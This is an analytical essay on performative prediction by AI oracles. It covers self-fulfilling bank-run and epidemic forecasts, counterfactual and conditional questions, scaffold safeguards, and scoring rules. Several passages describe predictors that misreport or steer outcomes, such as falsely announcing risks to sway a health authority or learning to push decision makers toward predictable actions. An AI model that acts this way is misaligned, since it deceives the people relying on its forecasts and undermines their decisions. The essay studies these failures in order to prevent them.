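In *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, Harel (2026) says that a prediction can defeat or fulfil itself only if people believe it and react to its content strongly enough to change the outcome. In the standard example, an economist forecasts a glut of wheat and a fall in its price. Growers who believe the forecast plant something else, so the glut never comes and the price may even rise.

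Neither eclipse forecasts nor weather forecasts meet the last condition. *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, by Zezulka and Genin, notes that weather forecasts help people decide whether to bring an umbrella but do not change the weather.

| Question | How people may react | Effect on the outcome | Cost of the counterfactual answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Will there be an eclipse? | They travel to see it | None | None |
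| Will it rain tomorrow? | They bring umbrellas | None | None |
| What will a company earn? | Investors add or withdraw money | Partial | Grows with investors' trust in the forecast |
| Who will win an election? | Supporters vote or stay at home | Uncertain, but could decide a close race | Probably small unless the race is close |
| Will a bank fail? | Depositors stay calm or withdraw their money | Large | Small if the answer keeps them calm, larger if it starts a run |
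| Will an outbreak become an epidemic? | A health authority takes measures | Large, and opposed to the forecast | Large |
| Will I accept this job? | The reader makes up her mind | Possibly total | The answer may be of no use to her |

Whether a forecast can affect the outcome depends on more than the subject of the question. Nobody can change tomorrow's rainfall, but a forecast of how many drivers a flood will strand may keep them at home. A forecast about a bank will probably change nothing if only one small depositor hears it. The time span matters too. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, mention Covid-19 forecasters who looked only a short way ahead so that new public health measures would have little time to affect the result.

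The restriction therefore leaves many questions unaffected, including most of those about natural science, mathematics and history, and forecasts that reach nobody who could act on them. It works worst for questions about the reader's own plans. An oracle might estimate an 80% chance that she would accept a job offer if she had never asked, but she has asked, and she can do the opposite just to prove the estimate wrong. Harel calls a reaction "vicious" when people aim to falsify the prediction, and argues that a correct public prediction is then impossible. Even a cooperative reader probably wanted to know how each choice would turn out, rather than which one she would make.

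### The bank and the epidemic

If an oracle announces a probability p and the true probability after the announcement is q, its expected squared error is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term comes from chance and would remain even if the oracle had announced q. The second is the excess error from announcing p instead of q.

For the bank, the counterfactual answer is 0.2 and the true probability after the announcement is 0.1, so the excess squared error is (0.2 − 0.1)² = 0.01. This is a small loss of accuracy in exchange for an oracle that isn't rewarded for starting bank runs. The loss is larger if depositors are already nervous. If the probability without an announcement were 0.6, announcing it would raise the true probability to 0.98, and the excess squared error would be about 0.14.

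Suppose a health authority asks the oracle how likely a local outbreak is to become an epidemic. Without a forecast, the risk is 0.7. If the oracle announces a risk of 0.5 or more, the authority takes measures that reduce the true risk to 0.2. Otherwise, the authority does nothing and the risk stays at 0.7.

| Announced risk | True risk afterwards | Excess squared error | Total expected squared error |
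| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| 0.49 | 0.7 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.41 |

The counterfactual answer, 0.7, is wrong by 0.5 once the authority has read it, and its excess squared error is 25 times the bank's. Any other figure would also be wrong, because every announcement differs from the resulting risk by more than 0.2.

But the authority needs the 0.7 forecast to act. An announcement of 0.49 would be much closer to the truth, but it would leave the town with a 70% chance of an epidemic. Someone who judged the oracle only by its accuracy after publication would prefer this worse forecast. The error in the last row is large mostly because the forecast helped to prevent the epidemic.

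### Does the counterfactual answer describe the wrong world?

Heitzig objected to counterfactual questions because askers know they will read the answer, so if the outcome depends on what they come to believe, the counterfactual answer "describes the wrong world". Heitzig would instead have the oracle predict what will happen once somebody has read its answer.

The objection holds for a depositor who wants to know whether her savings are safe. She reads that the risk is 0.2, but once she and the other depositors have read that, the risk is 0.1. The objection is much less convincing for the health authority, which wants to know what will happen if it does nothing so that it can decide what to do. The correct answer to that question is 0.7.

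Zezulka and Genin make a similar argument about public services that use predictions to decide whom to help. They imagine gamblers who bet on which pneumonia patients will die and whose bets influence the doctors. If the gamblers predict that a patient is at low risk, the doctors send her home and she does badly, but if they predict high risk, she gets intensive care and does well. To be right, they have to predict a middling risk, which gets her middling care and a middling outcome. That forecast is self-consistent, but the patient is worse off than she would have been with intensive care.

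This is a reason not to insist on self-consistent forecasts, but the counterfactual answer can still mislead. In the epidemic example, the risk if nobody reads the forecast is the same as the risk if nobody acts, because the authority does nothing without a forecast. If hospital reports would prompt it to act half the time even without a forecast, the counterfactual answer would be 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.45. The authority would read 0.45, conclude that it needn't act, and leave the risk at 0.7.

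The same problem arose with real medical records. Zezulka and Genin describe a model, based on a study from Pittsburgh, that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It gave a lower risk to patients with a history of asthma, who had died less often because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care. If doctors had used the predictions to decide whom to admit, they would have sent these patients home. The model predicted what would happen if doctors proceeded as usual, but a doctor could easily have read this as what would happen if they did nothing.

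Zezulka and Genin's remedy is to predict two outcomes, one with treatment and one without. For the epidemic, the oracle would report a risk of 0.7 without measures and 0.2 with them. Both figures stay correct after the authority reads them. Boeken and colleagues prove more generally that a forecast conditional on some response stays correct after publication if the forecast affects the outcome only through that response. Their example is climate scientists, who predict temperatures for several levels of pollution instead of guessing which level governments will choose.

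An oracle can answer such questions under any of the four bans. It has to predict how closing schools would affect an epidemic, but not whether its answer might lead anyone to close them. A reader who decides how to respond to the epidemic can therefore avoid most of the restriction's drawbacks by asking questions of this kind.

Heitzig's objection still applies when no reader controls how people respond to the forecast. The oracle can accurately forecast that the bank will probably survive if depositors stay calm and almost certainly fail if they run. A regulator who can guarantee deposits can use both forecasts, but a depositor still has to guess what the other depositors will do, which depends partly on the forecasts they get from the oracle. The same problem arises with elections and share prices.

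For the two-figure method, Zezulka and Genin also assume that reporting the figures doesn't change them. This assumption could fail if doctors became complacent after hearing that a patient would do well in hospital, or if the patient overheard an alarming estimate and responded less well to treatment.

Scoring conditional forecasts after publication brings back the incentive to steer. Suppose the risk of an epidemic is 0.95 without measures and 0.2 with them, and the authority chooses whichever option has the lower announced risk. An honest oracle announces both figures, the authority takes measures, and the oracle's expected squared error is 0.16. If the oracle falsely announces 0.96 for the case with measures, the authority does nothing, and the expected error falls to about 0.05. Nobody can check the 0.96, because the authority never takes the measures. Boeken and colleagues prove that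 ordinary proper scoring rules generally fail in this way, and they construct special ones that work. Training only on settled cases would avoid the problem, because the oracle's answers could not have affected which option anybody chose.

### Evidence that forecasts change outcomes

It is hard to measure how much a forecast changed its outcome, because nobody can observe the same event without the forecast. Harel suggests comparing a theory's record before and after people come to believe it. If the economist's theory predicted wheat prices well while it was private and stopped working once growers adopted it, their reaction is a likely cause, though other things may have changed over the same period.

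The Wisconsin evidence that Farina and Perdomo cite uses a cutoff, which gives a cleaner comparison. Students just above and just below the cutoff should otherwise be much alike, so the extra help probably explains the jump in graduation chances at the cutoff. Naito and Shirado's experiment with the two boxes is also evidence, since participants' choices moved towards forecasts that never changed.

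Job training shows how a prediction of failure could be self-fulfilling. In an earlier analysis of Swiss administrative data, Zezulka and Genin found that employment services were less likely to assign workers at high risk of long-term unemployment to the most effective programmes, even though these workers stood to benefit most. If caseworkers treated a high risk score as a reason not to spend money on someone, their decisions would help make the prediction true. A high failure rate would then look like good forecasting. Zezulka and Genin consider this more insidious than a self-defeating forecast, whose errors at least alert people that something is wrong.

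The Swiss data and the Pittsburgh records show how a forecast could do harm if people used it in a certain way, but they don't measure what happened after someone published one. The evidence for elections is weaker still. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) says only that a predicted result might change turnout by helping the underdog. The bank and epidemic figures are invented, so they show how the restriction can lead to harm but not how large that harm typically is.

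### How good AI forecasters are, and what the tests leave out

People are more likely to react to a forecaster with a good record, and AI systems now have one. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people selected for unusually accurate predictions. A perfect forecaster would score 100, and one who always said 50% would score 50. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) reports that the typical superforecaster scores 68.9 and the best specialized AI systems score 68.8. Ordinary people average 62.8, and language models with no special tuning score just over 61.

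The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems are being compared with human results from a single exercise in 2024. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells human forecasts, but the institute acknowledged the same weakness and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

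A tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus avoids this problem because people and AI systems compete in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, professionals had won by about 20 points.

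These results can be roughly compared with the error that the restriction adds. Harford explains that someone would score 68.9 by giving a 68.9% probability to each of a series of events that all happened. The squared error on each event would be about 0.10, compared with about 0.14 for a score of 62.8. The gap between ordinary people and superforecasters is therefore about 0.04. The bank's excess error of 0.01 is about a quarter of that gap, and the epidemic's excess error of 0.25 is about six times as large as the gap.

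A counterfactual oracle could still do very well on ForecastBench. Its questions, which come from prediction platforms and from records such as economic statistics and share prices, aren't designed to compare what happens when people read a forecast with what happens when they don't. Trivedi and colleagues object more broadly that a fixed benchmark, unlike people, doesn't respond to the system it tests. No major forecasting benchmark appears to score self-affecting questions as such, so the published rankings would not show how much the restriction hurts performance on them.

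Those rankings are also weak evidence of how well AI systems would make the conditional forecasts that the health authority needs. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts Alexander consulted expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters.

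Conditional questions can also mislead when the condition is a sign of how bad the situation is. If authorities take measures mainly in the worst outbreaks, the fact that one has taken measures suggests a severe outbreak. An oracle asked for the risk "if the authority takes measures" might therefore give a high figure even if the measures lower the risk. The authority needs a causal forecast, which treats the measures as imposed regardless of the outbreak's severity.

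Researchers can rarely check causal forecasts, because history happens only once. The institute is trying to get around this with Freeciv, a computer strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and replay it many times. They could test self-affecting questions the same way, by showing players a forecast in some replays and hiding it in others, then measuring how far off the counterfactual answer is. The size of the error might not carry over to banks or epidemics.

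### Advice, plans and dangerous requests

Some questions are dangerous to answer even though they carry no risk of a self-fulfilling answer, such as LawZero's example about making a deadly toxin. The chemistry, like the timing of an eclipse, doesn't depend on the oracle's answer, so the restriction doesn't make the answer less accurate. But it does prevent the oracle from inferring that a correct answer could help someone commit murder.

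The conflict is sharpest for today's commercial assistants. In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimizing harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. An assistant acts largely by answering people, so to follow this guidance it must consider the effects of its answers. The ban on inference forbids it to work out those effects, and the strict ban on use forbids it to refuse because of them.

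Developers could give a restricted oracle a list of forbidden subjects, and the oracle could then refuse to discuss toxins without predicting anything. But it would refuse a hospital pharmacist as well as a poisoner, and it would still answer dangerous questions about subjects that nobody thought to list.

The value of advice also depends on how the listener understands it. Zezulka and Genin point out that "this worker is at high risk of long-term unemployment" has two natural readings. One caseworker may conclude that the worker needs help, and another that help would be wasted. An adviser who can foresee the second reading will choose different words. A restricted oracle can't adjust its wording this way, but it can avoid this particular confusion by giving the worker's chances with and without training.

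The restriction makes an oracle less useful for planning when the plan depends on the oracle's further help. An oracle can evaluate a plan by predicting what would happen if people carried it out. But a good plan for a long project might begin with a cheap experiment because the oracle will be able to interpret the results. An oracle that can't take its own later answers into account will undervalue that plan.

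The restriction also has a benefit here. Zezulka and Genin imagine modellers who want more unemployed women to receive training. Caseworkers in Graz reserve places for people at moderate risk, so the modellers label more women as moderate risk. This works until the caseworkers notice the shift in scores, stop trusting the labels and start reserving places for people at low risk, who are more often men. Even well-intended steering can fail once people suspect it, and it leaves them without accurate figures to debate. Under the updated Model Spec, models should also strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, which is a reason to give the caseworkers accurate predictions and let them decide.

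### Giving the work to another component, or to people

Supporters of restricted predictors reply that a separate part of the system can prevent harm. LawZero leaves this to the scaffold, which withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would add too much risk. LawZero accepts that the predictor doesn't care about moral principles and considers this an advantage. The predictor can still predict whether an action would violate one.

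This is a good defence of the ban on reward, because the predictor is still allowed to answer questions about the effects of its own answers. It doesn't support the stricter bans in the same way, because a predictor that can't infer the effects of its answers can't predict for the scaffold whether releasing one would be dangerous. Developers would need a second model that does reason about those effects, and would then have to keep that model from steering events. Limiting the second model to approving or rejecting answers would give it fewer ways to steer, but a series of approvals and rejections can still influence events.

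As with erased forecasts, depositors may treat a withheld answer as a warning, especially if the scaffold withholds only alarming answers. To prevent this, it would have to withhold some harmless forecasts too, or refuse all questions about whether banks will fail. An estimate of the harm from withholding should include depositors' reaction to it.

People can do some of the work instead. The health authority can take the two risk figures, weigh them against the drawbacks of closing schools and answer to the public for its decision. Harford argues that forecasting is often valuable in itself because it makes experts and decision makers think through the possibilities together. Leaving the decision with people preserves part of that process.

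This works for a few large decisions but not for an assistant that answers millions of questions a day. Heitzig suggests a compromise in which the predictor gives a range for the probability of harm instead of a single number. The scaffold could then release the answer, withhold it or defer the decision, and people would need to review only the deferred cases. Whether the right cases are deferred would still depend on the predictor's estimates.

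## If the model may take its own influence into account, who chooses among the self-consistent answers?

The main alternative to the restriction lets an oracle work out how people will react to each possible answer, but takes away its freedom to choose among the answers that would come true. An acceptable answer p has to satisfy

p = P(event | do(answer = p)).

The right-hand side is the reaction function g(p). As in the Scientist AI, do(...) keeps the predictor from treating its own answer as evidence. Heitzig notes that this precaution matters only if the predictor models the process that produces its report. If ordinary code supplies the predictor with hypothetical reports, do(...) makes no difference.

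The equation can have several solutions, or none.

### When a self-consistent answer exists

Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), and Herbert Simon proved that a correct public prediction exists if the reaction function is continuous, meaning it has no jumps.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey *Performative Prediction* reproduces a drawing of Simon's argument. The horizontal axis shows the announced probability, and the vertical axis shows the resulting probability. Self-consistent answers lie on the diagonal from the bottom left to the top right. The curve of g can't be below the diagonal at an announcement of 0 or above it at an announcement of 1, so an unbroken curve has to meet the diagonal somewhere. For forecasts with more than two outcomes, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same result.

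A continuous reaction function guarantees at least one self-consistent answer, but a discontinuous one can have one too. The bank's reaction function jumps at 0.5 and still has two self-consistent answers, 0.1 and 0.98. In the epidemic example, the risk is 0.7 after an announcement below 0.5 and 0.2 after any other, so no answer is self-consistent.

*Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) cites the sociologist Richard Henshel as an example of critics who think the theorem rarely applies to real societies because continuous reaction functions are unrealistic. Jordan (1980) found in *On the predictability of economic events* that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the prediction uses only a very narrow class of data. Continuity seems more plausible when many people react, each with a different threshold, than when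 one official applies a cutoff.

A self-consistent answer can also be a bad one. Suppose the health authority gradually strengthens its measures as the announced figure rises from 0.4 to 0.6, so that the risk falls linearly from 0.7 to 0.2. The only self-consistent answer is then about 0.49. That answer is accurate, but it leaves the town with a risk of 0.49 when full measures would cut it to 0.2.

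Self-consistent answers correspond to the stable models that Perdomo and colleagues defined in 2020, which retraining leaves unchanged. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) explains that nobody could use the data such a model has influenced to show that a different model would have been better. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, the best forecast of an event with probability g(p) is g(p), so a single probability p is stable exactly when g(p) = p, as Oesterheld and colleagues point out. A forecast is "performatively optimal" if it has the lowest error once its influence is counted. In the mild-reaction example, 0.3 is stable but 0 is optimal.

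Finding a stable model can be hard even when one exists. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) places a version of this problem in PPAD, a class of search problems that always have a solution but for which nobody knows a generally fast method. But when the prediction is a single probability rounded to two decimals, a computer can try all 101 values.

If no single answer is stable, a random mixture of answers like those of Farina and Perdomo may be. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) gives a method of finding such a mixture with exponentially fewer releases. For the epidemic, an oracle could announce 0.49 in 60% of towns and 0.50 in the rest. The average risk would be 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.5, close to the average forecast. On the resulting data, no single forecast would lower the squared error by more than about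 0.003. But every town's forecast would be wrong by 0.21 or 0.30, and a random draw would decide which towns took protective measures.

### Would people reject the bad answers?

Honesty alone doesn't determine which self-consistent answer an oracle gives, so something else has to. Readers might influence the choice, since people won't carry out a plan if the forecast says it will end badly for them. Hubinger and colleagues object that this only requires the forecast future to look good, which gives a model an incentive to search for predictable futures that seem good to its readers. Rubi and Johannes think this incentive may be limited, because a future only has to look good enough for people to go along with it.

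Neither point helps the bank. Every depositor can see that a run would hurt depositors as a group, but if she expects the others to withdraw their money, she does best to withdraw hers too.

### Written criteria

Bengio and colleagues leave the choice to the scaffold and require its criteria to be explicit and open to audit. They would accept calibration and other measures computed from the fixed training data, standard test results, and the size of the mismatch between p and g(p). They would also accept a preference for the answer with the lower predicted probability of a named harm.

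For the bank, the mismatch is zero at both 0.1 and 0.98, so the harm criterion has to break the tie, and it selects 0.1. Someone has to define the harm. Bengio and colleagues concede that a definition that could withstand strong optimization would arguably solve the whole alignment problem. They think theirs can be imperfect because it is used only in the scaffold's safety check and in their analysis, never to train the predictor.

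When no answer is self-consistent, they suggest that the scaffold release an answer that makes the mismatch roughly as small as possible. This rule does harm in the epidemic example, even though it sounds neutral.

| Announced risk | True risk afterwards | Mismatch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

Among announcements with two decimals, 0.49 has the smallest mismatch, 0.21. The scaffold therefore announces 0.49, the authority does nothing, and the risk stays at 0.7. Announcing 0.50 would have reduced the risk to 0.2.

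The scaffold's safety check wouldn't catch this, because the risk is also 0.7 if the oracle gives no answer. Bengio and colleagues say that cases where withholding an answer is itself risky need a separate analysis.

The result depends on where the authority sets its cutoff. If the authority acted at 0.40 instead of 0.50, the mismatch would be 0.31 just below the cutoff and 0.20 at it. Under the same rule, the announced figure would then be 0.40, and the town would get its measures. The result switches at a cutoff of about 0.45, which is halfway between 0.2 and 0.7 and has no medical meaning.

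*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives a similar example about intensive care. A hospital gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. For one type of patient, the actual chance of dying is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. A forecast of exactly 70% has the best expected score and the smallest mismatch, but it is just low enough to deny these patients the extra care, so it leads to the most deaths.

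The scaffold could choose the answer that leads to the least harm and use the mismatch only to break ties. It would then announce 0.50 for the epidemic, and the risk would fall to 0.2. But it would be choosing that figure for its effect on the authority's actions, despite having calculated that the figure would be wrong by 0.30. This is steering, even though anyone could read the code that does it. Reporting both the risk with measures and the risk without them would avoid the false figure.

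### Scoring rules that reward honesty

Developers could also change how they score a predictor, so that it does best by being honest even when its prediction can affect the outcome. Most work on scoring rules assumes that predictions have no such effect. Boeken and colleagues quote a 1956 paper by John McCarthy that explicitly assumes that neither the forecaster nor the person who asked for the forecast can influence the event.

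Switching to another strictly proper scoring rule doesn't solve the problem. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under every such rule, a false answer sometimes scores better than the only self-consistent one, even when people's reactions dampen the forecast's influence.

For questions with two outcomes, the researchers found a partial remedy. If developers know a limit on how steeply the true probability responds to the announced one, they can construct a scoring rule that makes the best-scoring forecast as close to the truth as they like.

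The drawback is that the scoring rule then penalizes some errors far more than others. Suppose the true probability moves by at most half as much as the announcement, as in the mild-reaction example, and developers want forecasts within 0.01 of the truth. Under the researchers' rule, the penalty for a small error near a probability of 2/3 is about 360 times the penalty for the same error near 1/2. If developers want forecasts within 0.005, the factor is about 130,000. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every scoring rule that achieves this accuracy has the same kind of imbalance. A model trained this way might be much less accurate near 1/2.

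With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. The remedy also doesn't cover the bank as described, because a sudden jump has no limit on its steepness.

Even where the remedy works, the predictor will favour either the highest or the lowest self-consistent answer. Oesterheld and colleagues give a smooth version of the bank run, with self-consistent answers of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Under their rule, a self-consistent answer scores better the more probability it gives to the outcome the developers listed first. The predictor therefore does best near 0.9 if they listed "run" first, and near 0.1 if they listed "no run" first. The order of the outcomes could decide whether the bank survives.

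In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) adds audits to a model with two outcomes and constructs a simple class of scoring rules that discourages manipulation in that model. Prediction markets are another possibility. Oesterheld and colleagues show that a market's forecast is close to self-consistent if each trader has little weight, because no trader can then gain much by moving the forecast. This still doesn't determine which self-consistent forecast the market reaches.

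### Making predictors compete

Hudson proposes scoring two or more predictors against each other. A decision maker asks each one what would happen under every available action, then takes the action that looks best.

As with the conditional forecasts of the epidemic, a single predictor can gain by lying. In an example that Hudson takes from Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, action A succeeds 50% of the time and action B 25% of the time. If the predictor is honest, the decision maker chooses A and the predictor's expected logarithmic loss is 0.69. If it claims that A succeeds only 20% of the time, the decision maker chooses B and the expected loss falls to 0.56, because B's result is easier to predict. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that if the decision maker always takes the action with the best forecast, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent a single predictor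 from gaining this way.

Hudson's remedy is to subtract the average score of the other predictors from each predictor's own score. If one predictor makes the world easier to predict, an honest rival benefits equally and the gain cancels out. Suppose one predictor falsely gives A a 20% chance of success and its honest rival gives it 50%. The decision maker uses the more favourable report on each action, so she still chooses A. The first predictor's expected loss is 0.92, about 0.22 more than the rival's 0.69.

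Hudson proves that if all the predictors know the true probabilities, the decision maker takes the action she would most prefer in every equilibrium, meaning every set of reports that no predictor could improve on alone. Each predictor has an incentive to be honest about the chosen action and gains nothing by lying about the others. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes, actions and predictors alike, only zero-sum rules of this kind can achieve this. Hudson therefore thinks such an incentive for honesty is unlikely to arise by accident.

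Hudson tested the idea in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. Standard training was set up to reward predictors for influencing the decision. These predictors became the most accurate about whichever action the decision maker took, because they pushed her towards predictable ones. Their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, both kinds of accuracy rose and her results kept improving.

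In another experiment, Hudson started with predictors that had already learned to manipulate. Scoring two slightly different predictions from the same network against each other eliminated the manipulation faster and more fully than just removing the reward for it. This is encouraging, but a simulation this small is weak evidence of how a capable language model would respond.

The method also requires someone who can choose the action, as a hospital can when it decides who gets intensive care. Nobody chooses for all the depositors. If two competing predictors publish forecasts about the bank, each scores zero whether they both announce 0.1 or both announce 0.98. The competition removes the reward for starting a run, but it doesn't determine which answer they give.

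Like the agents that Meulemans and colleagues study, identical predictors might also reason that they will both make the same report. They would then expect a tie whatever they reported, so the scores would give them no reason to be honest.

### Reporting a set of answers

Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities. A mathematical rule determines the set, so the oracle has nothing to choose. In the example of the founder who asks about her startup, the chance of success is 0.4 if the oracle announces nothing, and the self-consistent answers are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. Asking repeatedly leads to 0.1 from any starting point below 0.8, and to 0.9 from any above it.

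It is too weak to require only that the true probability after the announcement lie in the announced set. The set containing only 0.1 passes, and so does the set containing only 0.9, so the oracle would still have to choose between them. The full range from 0 to 1 always passes, but it is useless.

Heitzig's stronger requirement takes into account that a reader may narrow the set down and act on only part of it. Let f(C′) be the probability of success if the founder acts on a part C′ of the announced set C. The empty part stands for no announcement. The operator F collects the results for every part:

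F(C) = { f(C′) : C′ is a part of C }.

The oracle must report the smallest set C for which F(C) = C, meaning that C contains exactly the probabilities that could result from acting on some part of it. This set exists because adding probabilities to C can only add results to F(C), and the Knaster-Tarski theorem guarantees that an operator with this property has a smallest fixed point. The theorem doesn't require continuity. If the answer can't affect the outcome, the set contains only the ordinary single answer.

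To calculate the set for the startup, we also need to know how the founder reacts to several figures at once. Heitzig assumes that she responds to the middle of the range, and that a wide range unsettles her and pulls her chance of success towards 0.4. The calculation then starts with an empty set and adds to it.

1. With no announcement, the chance of success is 0.40, so the set must contain 0.40.
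2. If she acts on 0.40, the chance becomes 0.31, so the set must contain that too.
3. If she acts on 0.31 alone, the chance becomes 0.23, and if she acts on both figures, it becomes 0.27.
4. Repeating this gives every figure from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus scattered points up to 0.40.

The result leaves out 0.8 and 0.9 because no one starting from 0.4 would reach them. Heitzig also offers an even-handed version, the smallest such set that contains the baseline and all the self-consistent answers. For the startup, it runs from 0.10 to 0.90.

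Scattered points are awkward to report, so Heitzig also considers allowing only intervals. The theorem for this case assumes that g is continuous and never falls as p rises, and that announcing a range never produces a result outside the span of results its individual figures would produce. The smallest interval then runs from the no-announcement baseline to the equilibrium reached by starting there and asking repeatedly. The assumption about ranges fails in the startup example, because ambiguity pulls the result towards 0.4, but calculating the interval directly still gives 0.10 to 0.40.

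The method works on the epidemic example, even though no single answer there is self-consistent. With no announcement the risk is 0.7, and announcing 0.7 makes it 0.2. Announcing 0.2 makes it 0.7 again, so the smallest set contains 0.2 and 0.7. These are the risks with and without measures, though the set doesn't show which is which. The authority lowers the risk to 0.2 if it acts on the higher figure, but takes no measures if it averages the two to 0.45.

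For the bank, the smallest set contains 0.1 and 0.2, so depositors who react to the highest figure they see would stay calm. The even-handed set also contains 0.98, so the same depositors would start a run. If the bank's risk with no announcement were 0.6, even the smallest set would contain 0.98, and these depositors would start a run after seeing it.

### Does a fixed rule remove steering?

All these rules keep the oracle from choosing whichever answer suits it in a particular case. But whoever writes the rule still influences what happens, as the epidemic example shows.

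| Rule | Announcement | Risk afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smallest mismatch | 0.49 | 0.7 |
| Least harm, then smallest mismatch | 0.50 | 0.2 |
| Stable mixture | 0.49 in 60% of towns, 0.50 in the rest | 0.7 or 0.2, by chance |
| Smallest self-consistent set | 0.2 and 0.7 | 0.2 if the authority acts on the higher figure |

The choice between Heitzig's two sets also affects the founder's chance of success. According to the formula for her reactions, that chance is about 0.22 if she hears the smallest set and 0.41 if she hears the even-handed one. Heitzig calls this choice "a real modelling decision" and argues that both versions leave the oracle itself nothing to choose. That is true, but whoever writes the rule can nearly double her chance of success by choosing the even-handed set.

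Having an author write a rule for the choice is still an improvement. People can read the rule, try it on invented cases and object before anyone uses it, but they can't do any of this with a preference hidden inside a network. The author also chooses once for many questions, usually without knowing which banks or founders the rule will affect. This protection is weaker when the author can foresee the questions. For example, a large bank that helped write a rule for bank forecasts would know quite well who the rule favoured.

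A fixed rule also leaves the predictor a way to steer, because the rule uses the predictor's own estimates. Suppose the founder's true baseline were 0.79. Under the conditions of Heitzig's theorem, the correct interval would run from 0.10 to 0.79, but if the predictor reported 0.81, it would run from 0.81 to 0.90. An error of 0.02 would turn a discouraging answer into a very encouraging one, even though the scaffold had followed its rule exactly.

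Such an error would be hard to detect, because nobody can check the predictor's estimates for announcements that people never receive. Heitzig leaves this problem open. A fixed rule therefore prevents steering only if the predictor's estimates are honest, which depends on how developers trained it.
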